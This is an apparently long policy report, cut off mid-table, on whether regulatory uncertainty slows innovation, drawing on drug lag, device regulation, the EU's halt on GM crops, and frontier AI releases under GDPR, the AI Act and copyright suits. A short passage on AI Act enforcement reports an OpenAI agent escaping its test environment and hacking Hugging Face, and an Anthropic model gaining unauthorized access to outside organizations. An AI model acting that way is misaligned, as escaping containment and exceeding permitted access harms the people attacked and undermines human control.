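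Grabowski and colleagues estimated the law's effect by assuming that, without it, American productivity would have declined at the British rate of about 15 percent a year. They attributed the additional fall after 1961 to the law, which by this estimate multiplied the cost of a new drug by 2.3. They also measured strictness by the FDA's average review time, which rose from 7 months before 1962 to 27 months from 1967. On this measure, the law multiplied the cost by about 1.8. If research spending had stayed the same, cost increases of this size would mean 44 to 57 percent fewer new drugs. They attributed more than a third of the total rise in costs during the first decade to regulation.

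They meant these estimates to be low. The British decline probably includes some effects of Britain's own safety reviews, and of American law on British companies that sold in the United States. However, their first estimate may count some of an earlier fall in introductions as an effect of the law. It treats the law as in force from the start of 1962, although Congress did not pass it until October and introductions had already fallen sharply. The estimate based on review times, which rose gradually, has less of this problem and is the lower of the two.

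Later events in Britain support their reading. After Britain began to require proof of effectiveness in 1971, its research productivity fell by more than half, while America's fell by only a quarter.

American law also seems to have reduced the supply of new drugs elsewhere. During the 1960s the number of American discoveries reaching Britain fell steeply, which explains much of the decline in new drugs there. British patients could get many existing drugs sooner than Americans, but neither group could get drugs that companies had decided not to develop. In AI terms, the law delayed frontier development as well as deployment in the United States, partly because it governed the market where companies expected to earn the most.

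### Thirty years of lag

Later studies repeated Wardell's comparison. The table gives the ratio of drugs in each group.

| Period | Drugs that reached Britain first, for each that reached the US first | Drugs sold only in Britain, for each sold only in the US |
|---|---|---|
| 1962–71 | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| 1972–76 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 1977–87 | 2.8 | 1.3 |

The figures for 1972 to 1976 come from *The drug lag revisited* (Wardell, 1978), and those for 1977 to 1987 from *The drug lag* (1989). Over time, fewer British drugs failed to reach the United States, but those that arrived were more likely to come late. As with cromolyn sodium, part of this shift may occur because drugs missing from an early count appear as late arrivals in the next.

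Wardell gave several reasons why the lag narrowed in the 1970s. US regulators had become more realistic and British regulators more cautious, American trials had improved, and foreign companies had become better at entering the US market. He could not tell how much each had contributed. The lag then stopped narrowing. According to *The drug lag*, it was 1.9 years in both 1978–82 and 1983–87.

In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act to reduce the backlog of drug applications. Companies paid a fee when they applied for approval, and the FDA used the money to hire reviewers and committed to deadlines. The National Academies' *Regulatory Authorities for Drug Safety* credits the scheme with speeding up review and approval. By the end of the 1990s a typical review took little more than a year.

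Most new drugs now reach the United States before any other country. User fees are probably only part of the reason. American prices are high and most other rich countries control theirs, so companies have a strong incentive to launch in the United States first. The lag closed even though Congress kept the main requirement of the 1962 amendments, that companies prove a drug works.

Faster review did not produce a lasting increase in new drugs. Approvals rose to about 50 in 1996, largely because the FDA was clearing a backlog, and then returned to their usual range. The FDA approved only 21 new drugs in 2008. More reviewers can shorten a queue, but they do little to lower the cost of trials or make it easier to find drugs that work.

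The size of the barrier also seems to matter for generic drugs (copies of medicines whose patents have expired), which have a similar scheme. *Peltzman Revisited* reports that after Congress renewed the scheme's fees in 2017 and the FDA lowered barriers, many more companies entered the market and prices fell.

The American lag lasted about thirty years and ended after Congress paid for faster decisions. Companies did not learn to avoid the delay, although the second premise of the AI argument suggests they might.

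### Late drugs and lost drugs

The average lag can mislead because it leaves out medicines that are sold abroad but never reach a country. Japan's authorities have long worried about *drug lag*, and now also worry about this *drug loss*. *Transition from drug lag to drug loss in pediatric oncology* compares approvals of children's cancer drugs in Japan and the United States. Among drugs that Japan eventually approved, the median wait after American approval was 48.9 months for those approved before 2017 and 21.1 months for those approved later.

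This apparently large improvement counts only drugs that Japan has approved. When the researchers included the others, the share of recent drugs with Japanese approval stopped rising after about two years, and many of the rest remained unavailable. The wait also looks shorter partly because a recent drug that will take six years to reach Japan is not yet among those approved.

The same caution applies to China. *Trends, lag and characteristics of rare disease drug approval* compares 425 rare-disease products that both countries have approved. The median Chinese lag was 32.3 years for products from 1983–87 and about 1.4 years for those from 2018–22. The study credits this fall to regulatory reform, but a drug from 2018 could not have been decades late by 2022, so part of the fall would have appeared whatever the regulator did.

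According to *Bridging the new drug access gap between China and the United States*, an earlier study found that China's access to new drugs lagged the United States or the EU by a median of 3.7 years. Since 2015 the Chinese regulator has reviewed important drugs first and approved some on early evidence. It has also adopted implied licensing, which lets a company begin a trial if the regulator does not object in time. As under American law before 1962, a slow regulator can no longer block work by doing nothing.

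### What the extra delay buys

Drug lag measures the downside of slow approval, and the benefit is harder to see. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2018) estimated both for coronary stents, the small mesh tubes that hold open narrowed heart arteries. In Europe, private bodies approved stents after checking their safety. The FDA also required evidence of effectiveness, which often meant a large randomized trial.

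From 2004 to 2013, European doctors had an average of 39 stents to choose from, compared with 11 for American doctors. Stents that reached both markets arrived in Europe about 10 months earlier. Most stents sold in Europe never reached the United States, but they made up only 23 percent of the stents European doctors used.

American doctors knew more about the stents they could use than European doctors did. Researchers had published a clinical trial for 85 percent of the stents that the FDA approved, compared with 20 percent of those sold only in Europe. The trials for FDA-approved stents were also 4.7 times as large.

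To test whether this information was useful, Grennan and Town compared stents already on sale in Europe that were going through American trials with those that were not. At first, European doctors' use of both groups was equally unpredictable. As the trials went on, use of the stents in trials became steadier and increased, but neither change occurred for the others. Doctors appeared to learn almost nothing simply from using stents, which is unsurprising because nobody was systematically tracking how patients fared with each one.

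The two economists then used a market model to estimate the best trial length. American rules were statistically indistinguishable from the best policy. European patients and companies together would gain 3 to 7 percent from trials at least 16 months longer. Europe benefited from American strictness and would have lost 6.4 percent if the United States had tested as little as Europe did. If regulators could learn as much from stents already on sale as from trials, at no extra cost, they could approve stents earlier, and the gain would be 15 to 18 percent.

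These results cover one device over ten years, and both regions checked that stents were safe. The model also leaves out any effect on earlier stages of innovation, such as stents that strict rules may have kept companies from inventing. It does show that a delay can be worthwhile when the regulator requires companies to use the time to learn something.

### What carries over to AI

American drug rules barred companies from selling a drug without approval. Companies knew this in advance, and they wanted access to the most valuable market in the world. Legal uncertainty over AI training data, by contrast, does not stop a developer from selling a model while a court considers whether training it was lawful. Drug lag is therefore better evidence for what a mandatory approval system would do to AI than for what lawsuits do.

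The length of any delay would depend largely on whether developers could release a model when the regulator missed its deadline. A proposed US framework would let them do so, as the 1938 drug law did for drug companies, and reviews under that law took about seven months on average. If developers had to wait for approval, as drug companies have since 1962, an understaffed federal testing centre would hold up every model in its queue. That could amount to a de facto moratorium, but only while the centre stayed understaffed. Drug companies agreed to pay for more reviewers because they gained from quicker decisions, and AI developers would have the same reason to do so and far more money.

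Delays that are tolerable in medicine could also be very long for AI. A ten-month delay made little difference over the life of a stent, but it is longer than the four-to-eight-month lead that the AI Futures Project thinks the leading country has. A model that waited 27 months for approval might be obsolete before its developer could sell it.

A drug earns nothing before approval. At an interest rate of 10 percent, an extra 20 months of waiting makes future sales worth about 15 percent less today, and it uses up part of the patent term. This is why a rule about selling drugs also changed which drugs companies tried to develop. The FDA's control over human trials then affected development directly.

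Before releasing an AI model, a developer can use it to write code, produce training data and run experiments for its successor. Requiring approval before release would still cost the company revenue that helps pay for the next training run, but the company's own research could continue. To slow development as the 1962 amendments did, an approval rule for AI would have to cover training or internal use as well as sale.

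## Biotechnology investment and research under unsettled rules

American drug law was demanding, but it was fairly clear that companies could not sell drugs without approval. Medical devices, nanomedicine and genetically modified crops have all gone through periods when companies did not know what regulators would require, or whether they would decide at all. The effect of this uncertainty is hard to isolate because unclear rules are often costly to follow too. A few economists have found cases where either the uncertainty or the cost changed much more than the other.

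### New medical devices without guidelines

The FDA has regulated medical devices only since 1976. A company with a new high-risk device, such as a pacemaker or heart valve, must support its application for FDA approval with clinical evidence, much as a drug company must. But device trials don't follow a standard pattern as drug trials do, and the FDA has often not worked out in advance what evidence it will accept. Acorn Cardiovascular, which made a device for shrinking enlarged hearts, believed in 2002 that it was close to approval. The FDA then recommended a much larger trial, which took three more years and cost the company $30 million.

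Ariel Stern, an economist, studied the regulatory delay that companies face for going first in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017). An earlier version, a chapter of Stern's *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (2014), covers 847 FDA-approved high-risk devices submitted from 1977 to 2007. The FDA sorts devices into narrow categories called product codes. Stern compared the first device in each code with the first one submitted after the pioneer had won approval. The pioneer spent 34 percent longer in review, or 7.2 months. Only the first device in a code faced a significant delay. Drugs showed a slight opposite trend, with each later drug for the same group of diseases taking about 2 percent longer than the one before.

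Stern tested whether the first device in a code waited longer because the FDA needed time to understand an unfamiliar technology. The test used heart and circulation devices, because the agency sometimes creates a new code for a familiar technology whose design has changed. The FDA approved the first implantable defibrillator, which corrects dangerous heart rhythms with electrical pulses, in 1984. From 1997 it gave some newer designs, including one with two electrodes in the heart instead of one, their own codes. The first defibrillator in each new code still waited longer, although the FDA had been assessing defibrillators for more than a decade. Once Stern accounted for whether a device was the first in its code, technical novelty did not explain any more of the delay.

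Published guidelines seem to shorten reviews. Companies first submitted drug-releasing stents for approval in 2002, but the FDA did not publish its criteria for judging them until 2008, after five applications and four approvals. Stern examined nine device types for which the agency issued guidance similarly late and found that approvals afterwards were about 40 percent faster on average, a reduction of 6.1 months. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* gives the reductions for four of the nine, from 2.8 months for heart valves to 6.6 months for drug-releasing stents.

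The FDA wrote this guidance after gaining experience with the devices, so experience may explain some of the reduction in approval time. But if experience were the main cause, approval times should have kept falling as the FDA approved more devices of the same type, and in the full sample they did not.

Stern roughly estimates that the delay costs a pioneer at least $6.7 million in tied-up capital, about 7 percent of the $94 million it takes to bring a high-risk device to market. Small firms may find this hard to afford. Among makers of heart and circulation devices, the share of financially constrained firms was 25 to 52 percent lower among pioneers than among followers, depending on how constraint is defined. The delay may not explain this gap, because inventing a new kind of device is expensive regardless of regulation. The data also exclude devices whose makers gave up before approval,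 so they don't measure how many inventions the uncertainty prevented.

Uncertainty delayed these companies because they could not sell anything until the FDA decided. It also affects where they sell. In a survey described in HealthExec's *Study*, more than two thirds of device makers called a predictable process "critically important" in choosing the country for a launch. InHealth paid for the work and published the result, and the question was about launches, not research.

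### What happened when the burden fell

*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) comes closer to measuring compliance burden. The FDA puts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class III devices generally need full approval with clinical evidence, which costs a company about $75 million on average. For Class II devices, the company usually has to show only substantial equivalence to a device already on the market, at an average cost of $24 million. Makers of Class I devices generally just register their factories.

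The FDA sometimes moves a whole type of medical device into a lower regulatory class. Companies find it hard to predict when this will happen, and for soft contact lenses the change took nearly ten years. The economist Parker Rogers compared the types that moved with similar types that did not, and followed both over time.

| | Moved from Class III to Class II | Moved from Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
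| Patent filings | Up 140–315% (range also covers applications to the FDA) | Modest rise |
| Entry by firms new to devices | Up 600% | Up 72% |
| Entry by established device firms | Fivefold increase | No change |
| Serious adverse events | No significant change | Significant fall |

The exact sizes of the effects are uncertain. In a 2023 draft, Rogers estimated a tenfold rise in new entrants after the first kind of move and a 200 percent rise after the second. The increase in patenting after a move to Class I was not statistically significant. The direction of the main results has not changed. Smaller firms with little experience of the FDA responded most, which suggests that the cost of compliance had been keeping them out.

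The move to Class II does not perfectly isolate the effect of regulatory burden, because it spared companies some uncertainty along with much of the cost. A Class III applicant has to guess what clinical evidence will satisfy the FDA, while a Class II applicant can compare its device with an existing product. Because the device types were already established, Rogers's results concern improvements to familiar products, not the kind of pioneering device that Stern studied.

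The move to Class I replaced a known requirement with more exposure to lawsuits. In the 1990s, companies that complied with Class II rules could often use their compliance as a defence when injured patients sued, a defence that companies in Class I did not have. Entry and patenting both rose after the move, which suggests that fear of the courts did not deter companies more than regulation had. Serious adverse events became less common, mainly among larger firms, which cannot escape a big judgment by going bankrupt. Rogers found no detectable change in safety in a later round of deregulation, after companies had lost the legal defence.

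Supporters of AI liability hope for roughly this result, in which companies are free to build but take more care because they may have to pay damages. The Class I devices, however, were products such as ventilator tubing, and engineers already understood how they could fail. Rogers warns that easing review early in a technology's life can raise risk.

Europe has moved toward stricter medical device rules, which have lengthened reviews. According to *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, the claim that these rules reduced innovation rested mostly on companies' own reports until 2026. An economic model published that year estimates how much companies' incentives weaken when longer reviews use up patent time. In the model, giving makers of the riskiest devices up to three more years of protection would increase development work aimed at Europe by about 13 percent. That figure depends on the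 model's assumptions, but slow reviews can weaken incentives in this way even when the rules are clear.

### Nanomedicine and the disputed direction of the effect

Kwon and colleagues looked for a case in which uncertainty about regulation rose while the rules stayed the same. In July 2007 an FDA task force reported on medicines that contain nanomaterials (extremely small engineered particles). It concluded that the existing rules were adequate but suggested that the route to approval might change, and the agency promised more specific guidance. The FDA did not release even a draft until 2011.

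To see whether companies were still turning research into products, Kwon and colleagues counted how often patents cited scientific papers on drug delivery with nanomaterials published between 2003 and 2012. They compared these with papers from the same years on synthetic biology, the engineering of living cells, which also has medical uses. After the FDA report, patent citations to new nanomedicine papers fell substantially relative to those for synthetic biology, and the fall was larger for papers on emerging topics. The timing of companies' submissions to the FDA around the 2011 draft also suggested that uncertainty had been holding back business activity.

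The comparison has weaknesses. Synthetic biology was growing quickly in these years, so nanomedicine could have fallen behind it without slowing down. The 2007 report also may not have increased doubt, since it told companies that the FDA did not plan a new regulatory system for their products, which should have reassured any that feared one.

Kwon and colleagues also review two studies that point in opposite directions. One found that US electricity companies invested less in new plant where the rules on renewable energy were unstable. The other found that, among 54 suppliers of equipment and packaging to food processors, those in more uncertain conditions pursued new technology more aggressively. A company may respond to uncertainty by cutting research, or by doing more so that it has alternatives ready once the rule is settled.

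The effect of strict regulation may also depend on how uncertain it is. *Regulation and Innovation Revisited*, which uses federal rules and the patents of 1,242 firms from 1994 to 2013, links stricter regulation to more innovation in some conditions and less in others, depending on how uncertain the regulation was and on the type of innovation. Brookings' *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* nonetheless considers the discouraging effect of uncertainty one of the more consistent findings in this field, especially for small firms. Together, the evidence supports a modest version of the first premise. Unclear rules often reduce investment, most clearly among small companies, but large ones with strategic reasons to continue may not respond.

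### When suppliers fear lawsuits

Doubt about liability can also stop work at a company nobody has sued. In the 1980s a small Texas company, Vitek, made jaw implants coated with Teflon, a plastic it bought from the chemical company DuPont. The implants broke down inside patients. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont, which had sold only a few cents' worth of material for each implant. DuPont won most of the cases, but defending them cost far more than it had earned from implants.

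In January 1993, DuPont told customers that it was changing its policy on supplying implant makers. In the letter, which Galasso and Luo reproduce in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, DuPont complained of the "unpredictable and excessive costs" of dealing with those manufacturers. Other plastics suppliers had similar fears, partly because of the lawsuits over silicone breast implants.

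The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo (2022) compared patents for implants with patents for medical devices that do not stay in the body, before and after suppliers became worried about liability. They report that implant patents fell by roughly a third relative to the other devices. Patents for the plastics used in implants did not fall significantly. The suppliers had many other customers and kept inventing, while the implant makers lost access to materials they needed. In 1998, Congress passed a law that protected suppliers of implant materials from most liability suits.

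This is one of the clearest cases in which legal risk reduced development as well as sales. It depended on suppliers who had little to lose by leaving. Frontier AI developers also rely on a few suppliers, especially of chips and cloud computing, but those suppliers earn a great deal from AI and so have strong reasons to stay. Insurers and publishers who license text are more like DuPont. Losing them would hurt a developer but probably wouldn't stop it from training a model.

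The effect looks different when patients sue the device makers themselves. Galasso and Luo's *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* combined records of lawsuits with data on new products from leading device firms. Sued firms became less likely to introduce new products, and so did their competitors in the same device category. But the firms did not patent less, and the decline did not spread to other categories. These lawsuits slowed deployment, while the early stages of development seem to have continued. However, a patent only shows that a company invented something, so the companies may still have spent less on turning inventions into products.

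### The threat of price controls in 1993

A proposed law can affect research even if it never passes. Bill Clinton became president in January 1993 after promising to reform American health care, and drug companies feared that the reform would limit their prices. The administration's bill, the Health Security Act, reached Congress later that year and failed in 1994.

Joseph Golec, Shantaram Hegde and John Vernon studied this episode in *Pharmaceutical R&D Spending and Threats of Price Regulation* (2010). They measured how each drug company's share price moved when news about the plan came out, taking a sharp fall as a sign that investors expected the company to lose a lot from price limits. The companies whose shares fell sharply went on to spend less on research than their earlier behaviour would have predicted. The economists conservatively estimated that the threat reduced research spending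 by about $1 billion.

Comparing companies in this way helps rule out causes that affected the whole industry equally, such as a general slowdown in discovery. But the companies most exposed to price limits may also have had other problems at the time, including weaker sets of drugs in development. The effect was also limited. American drug companies were spending more than $10 billion a year on research, and their spending grew quickly in the later 1990s.

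The companies understood what a price limit would mean, so in the terms of the investment example, the threat mostly worsened the odds. The episode suggests that a credible threat can reduce research spending years before any product reaches the market, but that the effect may fade once the threat disappears. For AI, a serious bill to cap profits or ban certain models is therefore a better comparison than an unresolved copyright question.

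### How Europe stopped approving genetically modified crops

From 1998 to 2004 the European Union approved no new genetically modified crops, although no law required it to stop. Scientists alter the DNA of these crops in the laboratory, in most commercial cases to make them resist insects or survive weedkillers. The halt is the closest precedent for a pause that arises from legal uncertainty, because companies could still apply for approval under a system that officially remained in place.

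Under a 1990 European directive, a company that wanted to sell a genetically modified crop applied to one member state. If that country supported the application and another objected, a committee of national governments voted on it. Approval required a qualified majority, a weighted vote that several countries together could block. If the committee reached no decision, the application went to national ministers, and if they also failed to act, the European Commission, the EU's executive, was supposed to adopt its own proposal.

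The last approvals came in October 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would try to have new approvals suspended until the EU had rules for labelling modified products and tracing them through the food chain. The five had enough votes to block a qualified majority. Facing this opposition, the Commission did not use its power to push applications through, and the applications piled up. Some governments also banned crops that the EU had already approved.

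The halt therefore had some of the features of an explicit pause. Five governments had publicly named a condition for lifting it, and approvals had visibly stopped. But it had no legal text, end date or official scope. The EU later argued before the World Trade Organization (WTO) that no moratorium existed and that each application had been delayed for its own reasons. Companies had no formal ban to challenge, and each had to guess whether its application was waiting for more evidence or for a change in politics.

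### What happened to research

The halt covered approval for sale, and companies could still ask national authorities for permission to run field trials. But Karine Lheureux and colleagues (2003), in a review for the European Commission's research centre, reported that notifications of new trials had dropped by about three quarters between 1998 and 2001. Among the companies and research institutes that answered their survey, about two fifths had cancelled projects on modified organisms in the previous four years. The share was about three fifths among private companies. The reasons respondents gave most often were the unclear legal situation and the uncertain market.

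The survey does not separate these two reasons, and respondents had an interest in blaming regulation. Still, it indicates that a halt on sales can reduce earlier stages of work at companies that have little other use for the results, such as seed and drug companies.

The effects also reached beyond Europe. In *The Contraction of Agbiotech Product Quality Innovation* (2009), Gregory Graff, David Zilberman and Alan Bennett tracked research on crops modified to improve the product itself, such as its nutritional value or shelf life. This research grew until the late 1990s and then contracted. Fewer new projects started, and fewer existing ones moved towards the market.

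The timing fits the European halt, but other things changed in the same years. The first modified tomato, designed to stay fresh longer, had already failed commercially, and getting a crop through regulators was expensive everywhere. Consumer hostility also mattered more for this group of crops because food companies have to sell them to shoppers as an improvement, which isn't necessary for weedkiller-tolerant soybeans that end up as animal feed.

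A foreign market can stop development at home, as happened with modified wheat. Monsanto, an American seed company, worked for years on wheat that could survive its weedkiller and applied for approval in North America. But American and Canadian farmers export much of their wheat, and buyers in Europe and Japan said they did not want a modified variety. Monsanto shelved the project in 2004. Like the 1962 drug law, the European halt had the most effect abroad where companies needed the closed market to earn back their investment.

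### The trade ruling

The United States, Canada and Argentina, which all grew modified crops for export, complained to the WTO in May 2003. In a ruling published in September 2006, a WTO panel found that the EU had applied a general de facto moratorium from June 1999 until at least August 2003, when the WTO set up the panel. The moratorium had caused "undue delay" in the approval procedures, which a WTO agreement on food safety and plant health forbids. The panel found similar delays in 24 of the 27 individual applications it examined. It also ruled against the national bans on approved crops, because the governments had not based them on proper risk assessments.

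The panel objected that the EU had not decided on applications for modified crops. It did not rule on whether the crops were safe, or whether the EU could refuse them after a proper review. It rejected the argument that governments could hold up applications while they waited for better rules or more settled science. A government that paused a technology by leaving applications unanswered could therefore face a legal challenge that an open refusal, with scientific reasons, might survive.

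The challenge did little to end the halt. By the time the panel ruled, the EU had already adopted its labelling and tracing rules, and in May 2004 the Commission had approved a modified sweetcorn for import as food. The rules largely met the five governments' condition, and approvals for import resumed, but approvals for growing crops in Europe hardly resumed.

### Why the halt lasted

The doubt persisted because few people in Europe had a strong reason to resolve it. In the late 1990s, after the mad cow disease crisis, many Europeans distrusted official assurances about food. British supermarkets began removing genetically modified ingredients from their own-brand products, and large food manufacturers followed. A farmer who planted a modified crop risked having no buyer for it, so a seed company had little to gain from approval.

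The halt also caused little hardship for most Europeans. Shops still had plenty of food, and livestock farmers could keep importing modified soybeans for feed because the EU had approved one important variety in 1996. Slow drug reviews in America, by contrast, had held back products that patients and doctors wanted. Governments that blocked modified crops had the support of most of their voters.

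Businesses and consumers already buy large amounts of AI services, and they would notice if new models stopped arriving. A halt caused by officials failing to decide would soon have powerful opponents among users as well as developers. Europe's experience with biotechnology suggests that such a halt can last for decades when customers do not want the product, but it gives little reason to expect a long halt when they do.

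### Where the work went on

Farmers elsewhere greatly expanded their planting of modified crops during the halt. The area planted worldwide rose from about 28 million hectares in 1998 to 81 million in 2004, according to ISAAA, an organization that promotes agricultural biotechnology. Most of the growth was in the Americas, and cotton in China and India added to it. Any worldwide delay is hard to see for insect-resistant and weedkiller-tolerant crops, the technology's main commercial uses.

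Some research also moved. In 2004 the Swiss company Syngenta announced that it would move its work on modified crops from Britain to North Carolina. In 2010 the German company BASF won EU approval for a modified potato that produced starch for industry, the only modified crop approved for growing in Europe since 1998. Two years later it stopped selling the potato there, citing a lack of acceptance, and moved its plant science headquarters to North Carolina.

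Only one genetically modified crop grows commercially in the EU, an insect-resistant maize called MON810 that the EU approved in April 1998. It covers less than 1 percent of the EU's maize land, and almost all of it is in Spain and Portugal. More than half of the member states have used a 2015 law to keep modified crops off all or part of their territory. Another insect-resistant maize has been awaiting approval since 2001. An EU court ruled in 2013 that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act on it. When ministers considered it the following year, 19 of the 28 governments opposed approval, which was not enough for a formal rejection. The Commission has still not approved it.

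## What unclear law has done to frontier AI so far

Nothing like Europe's long halt on genetically modified crops has happened to frontier AI. Data protection law delayed some models in Europe and kept others out, copyright suits have spent years in American courts, and in June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to switch off its two best models for almost three weeks. There is little evidence that developers built new models more slowly as a result.

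### Models that reached Europe late

The fullest count of late releases comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a paper by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organization. The paper covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of them in the EU and 7 percent in the UK, relative to the United States.

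Unclear laws rarely delayed the best models in Britain or the EU. Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. The EU waited once, for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Its web app arrived there 71 days after the American launch in March 2024, but European programmers could use the model from the first day through its API, which connects it to other software.

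GovAI traces most of the delays to data protection law, especially doubts about training on personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Britain kept in nearly the same form after leaving the EU, requires a company to have a legal ground for using information about people. Text from the web is full of such information, and developers cannot ask everyone for consent, so they rely on the ground of *legitimate interest*. They have to show that their purpose is lawful, that they need the data, and that people's rights do not outweigh their interest. When chatbots first became popular, regulators had not explained how this test applied to training a language model. It was also unclear how people's right to correct or erase their data applied to a trained model, from which data is hard to remove.

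Google opened its chatbot Bard to Americans and Britons in March 2023 and to most of the world in May. It reached the EU in July, after the Irish data protection authority, which supervises Google for the whole EU, complained that the company had given it too little information about privacy. Italy's regulator had blocked ChatGPT for four weeks that spring, so Google had reason to take the complaint seriously.

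Meta's experience shows the effect of slow guidance. In June 2024 it was about to start training AI models on the public posts of its adult European users. The Irish data protection authority asked it to wait, and Meta suspended the plan in both the EU and Britain. It resumed in Britain that September, after talks with the British regulator. In the EU, national regulators issued a joint opinion in December on how to apply the legitimate interest test to AI models, and Meta began training on European posts in May 2025. The pause lasted about three months in Britain and eleven in the EU, under almost the same law.

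Meta kept building models throughout, releasing Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and Llama 4 in April 2025, both before it could use the European posts. But it withheld some models from Europeans. In July 2024 it blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment" for its decision to withhold models that process images as well as text, and the licence for Llama 4 excluded companies based in the EU. Meta delayed or withheld about 26 percent of its releases in the EU and 15 percent in the UK, the highest shares of the four companies.

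### How the researchers assigned causes

The GovAI researchers used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each of the 68 delays and non-releases. They tentatively attributed 56 mainly to regulation. Nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that wasn't ready.

Companies' public explanations are an unreliable guide to why they delay or withhold products. A company that wants looser rules has reason to blame regulation for a delay that would have happened anyway, while one that is negotiating with a regulator may prefer to give no reason. Constantin (2026) reported in *Google adds three features to its AI plans* that Google had blocked Gemini Spark, an assistant that runs errands on the web, across the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK without explaining why. The AI Act can't be the whole reason, since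 it is not law in Switzerland or the UK. Data protection rules are a better guess because they are similar in all of these countries, but the cause could also be commercial.

The figure of 56 also combines the effects of legal uncertainty and compliance burden. Comparing the EU with Britain helps a little to separate the two, since their laws are so similar. GovAI thinks the EU's higher rate is probably due to tougher enforcement and slower clarification. The gap is four percentage points, or about 15 releases in eight years. Some of those 15 may have other explanations, such as the EU's larger number of languages or its Digital Markets Act, which restricts the largest technology platforms.

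The 68 cases probably involve fewer than 68 models, because a model that was late in both places appears to count twice. Eleven percent of 375 is about 41 and seven percent is about 26, which add up to roughly 68. The overall percentage also does not distinguish flagship models from minor variants.

The sample leaves out companies whose delays had other legal causes. Apple launched its AI features in the United States in October 2024 but did not bring them to iPhones in the EU until 31 March 2025, a delay it had blamed on the Digital Markets Act. Markeviciute reports in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that companies most often blame that law, the AI Act or data protection rules for late products.

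The method's larger limitation for studying a slowdown is that it cannot detect models that were never built. Because it measures each European release against the American one, it would also count a model as on time if a legal worry had delayed it everywhere by six months.

Delays became less common. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in Europe. GovAI suggests that regulators may have reduced the uncertainty by explaining how data protection law applies to chatbots. It also suggests that the companies had changed from research groups into businesses, with larger compliance departments and more to gain from selling everywhere. The mix of releases could matter too, since there would be fewer delays in a year when Meta released fewer models, even if no company had changed its behaviour.

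Whichever explanation is right, most of the effect had worn off within a little over three years of ChatGPT's release. This counts against the premise that legal uncertainty has a lasting effect, at least on model releases. The delays disappeared even though the GDPR's basic requirements stayed the same, much as the American drug lag closed while companies still had to prove that a medicine works.

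### The AI Act since August 2026

The EU's AI Act could have caused new delays, but GovAI found no strong evidence that it had delayed any release by May 2026, when GovAI's data end. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, though the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

Under the EU AI Act, developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. A developer must also notify the Commission when it knows it is developing such a model, so the law applies to a limited extent before release.

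The European Commission's AI Office can request information, test models and require safety measures. It can also make a company withdraw or recall a model, and fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, which would be $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion. The Commission says it prefers to start with technical talks with developers and use its formal powers only when talks are not enough.

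On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026), *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. In Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU says that supervision was very cooperative in the first year, but that officials now expect companies to have their documents ready.

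Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic have since become the first test of how far the Act reaches. In the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model also gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests.

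Lawyers disagree about whether the office can act on these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the companies' tests. If they are right, the Commission can keep a dangerous model away from European customers but cannot stop the developer from training it or using it internally.

On 11 September the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, nonetheless told reporters that it could restrict or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public over particular incidents. Such a threat adds to legal uncertainty because a company cannot know which incidents count as extreme.

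Meta's behaviour suggests that such uncertainty has not stopped releases. In 2025 Meta refused to sign the Commission's code of practice, a set of measures that developers can adopt to show they comply with the Act, saying that it created "a number of legal uncertainties for model developers". Meta still released its most capable model, Muse Wonder, on 12 October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, points out that Meta had not said whether it would publish the model's weights (its trained parameters), which affects how much documentation it owes the AI Office. Publishing them may make less difference than this suggests, because the exemption for open models does not cover those that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, and a frontier model probably belongs to that class.

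Four months of enforcement is too short to judge the Act. The EU amended it in 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers updated in October 2026, now shows the law taking full effect in 2028. Changing dates add to the uncertainty, although this change gives companies more time.

### Copyright and training data

Developers copy text when they collect, store and repeatedly process it to train a language model, and much of that text is under copyright. US law permits some copying without the owner's consent as *fair use*. To decide whether a use is fair, a judge considers the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original. Developers argue that a model extracts general patterns from a book and does not replace it. Authors reply that the companies copied whole books for profit and that a model can fill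 the market with competing text.

The 105 suits that Wilf-Townsend cites have produced few rulings on this question. The table covers four of the most important rulings and the case that many publishers are watching.

| Case | What the court decided | What happened to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence, Delaware, February 2025 | Copying legal summaries to build a rival research tool was not fair use | Ross had already closed in 2021, blaming the cost of the suit |
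| Bartz v. Anthropic, California, June 2025 | Training on books was fair use, but keeping a library of pirated copies was not | Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion |
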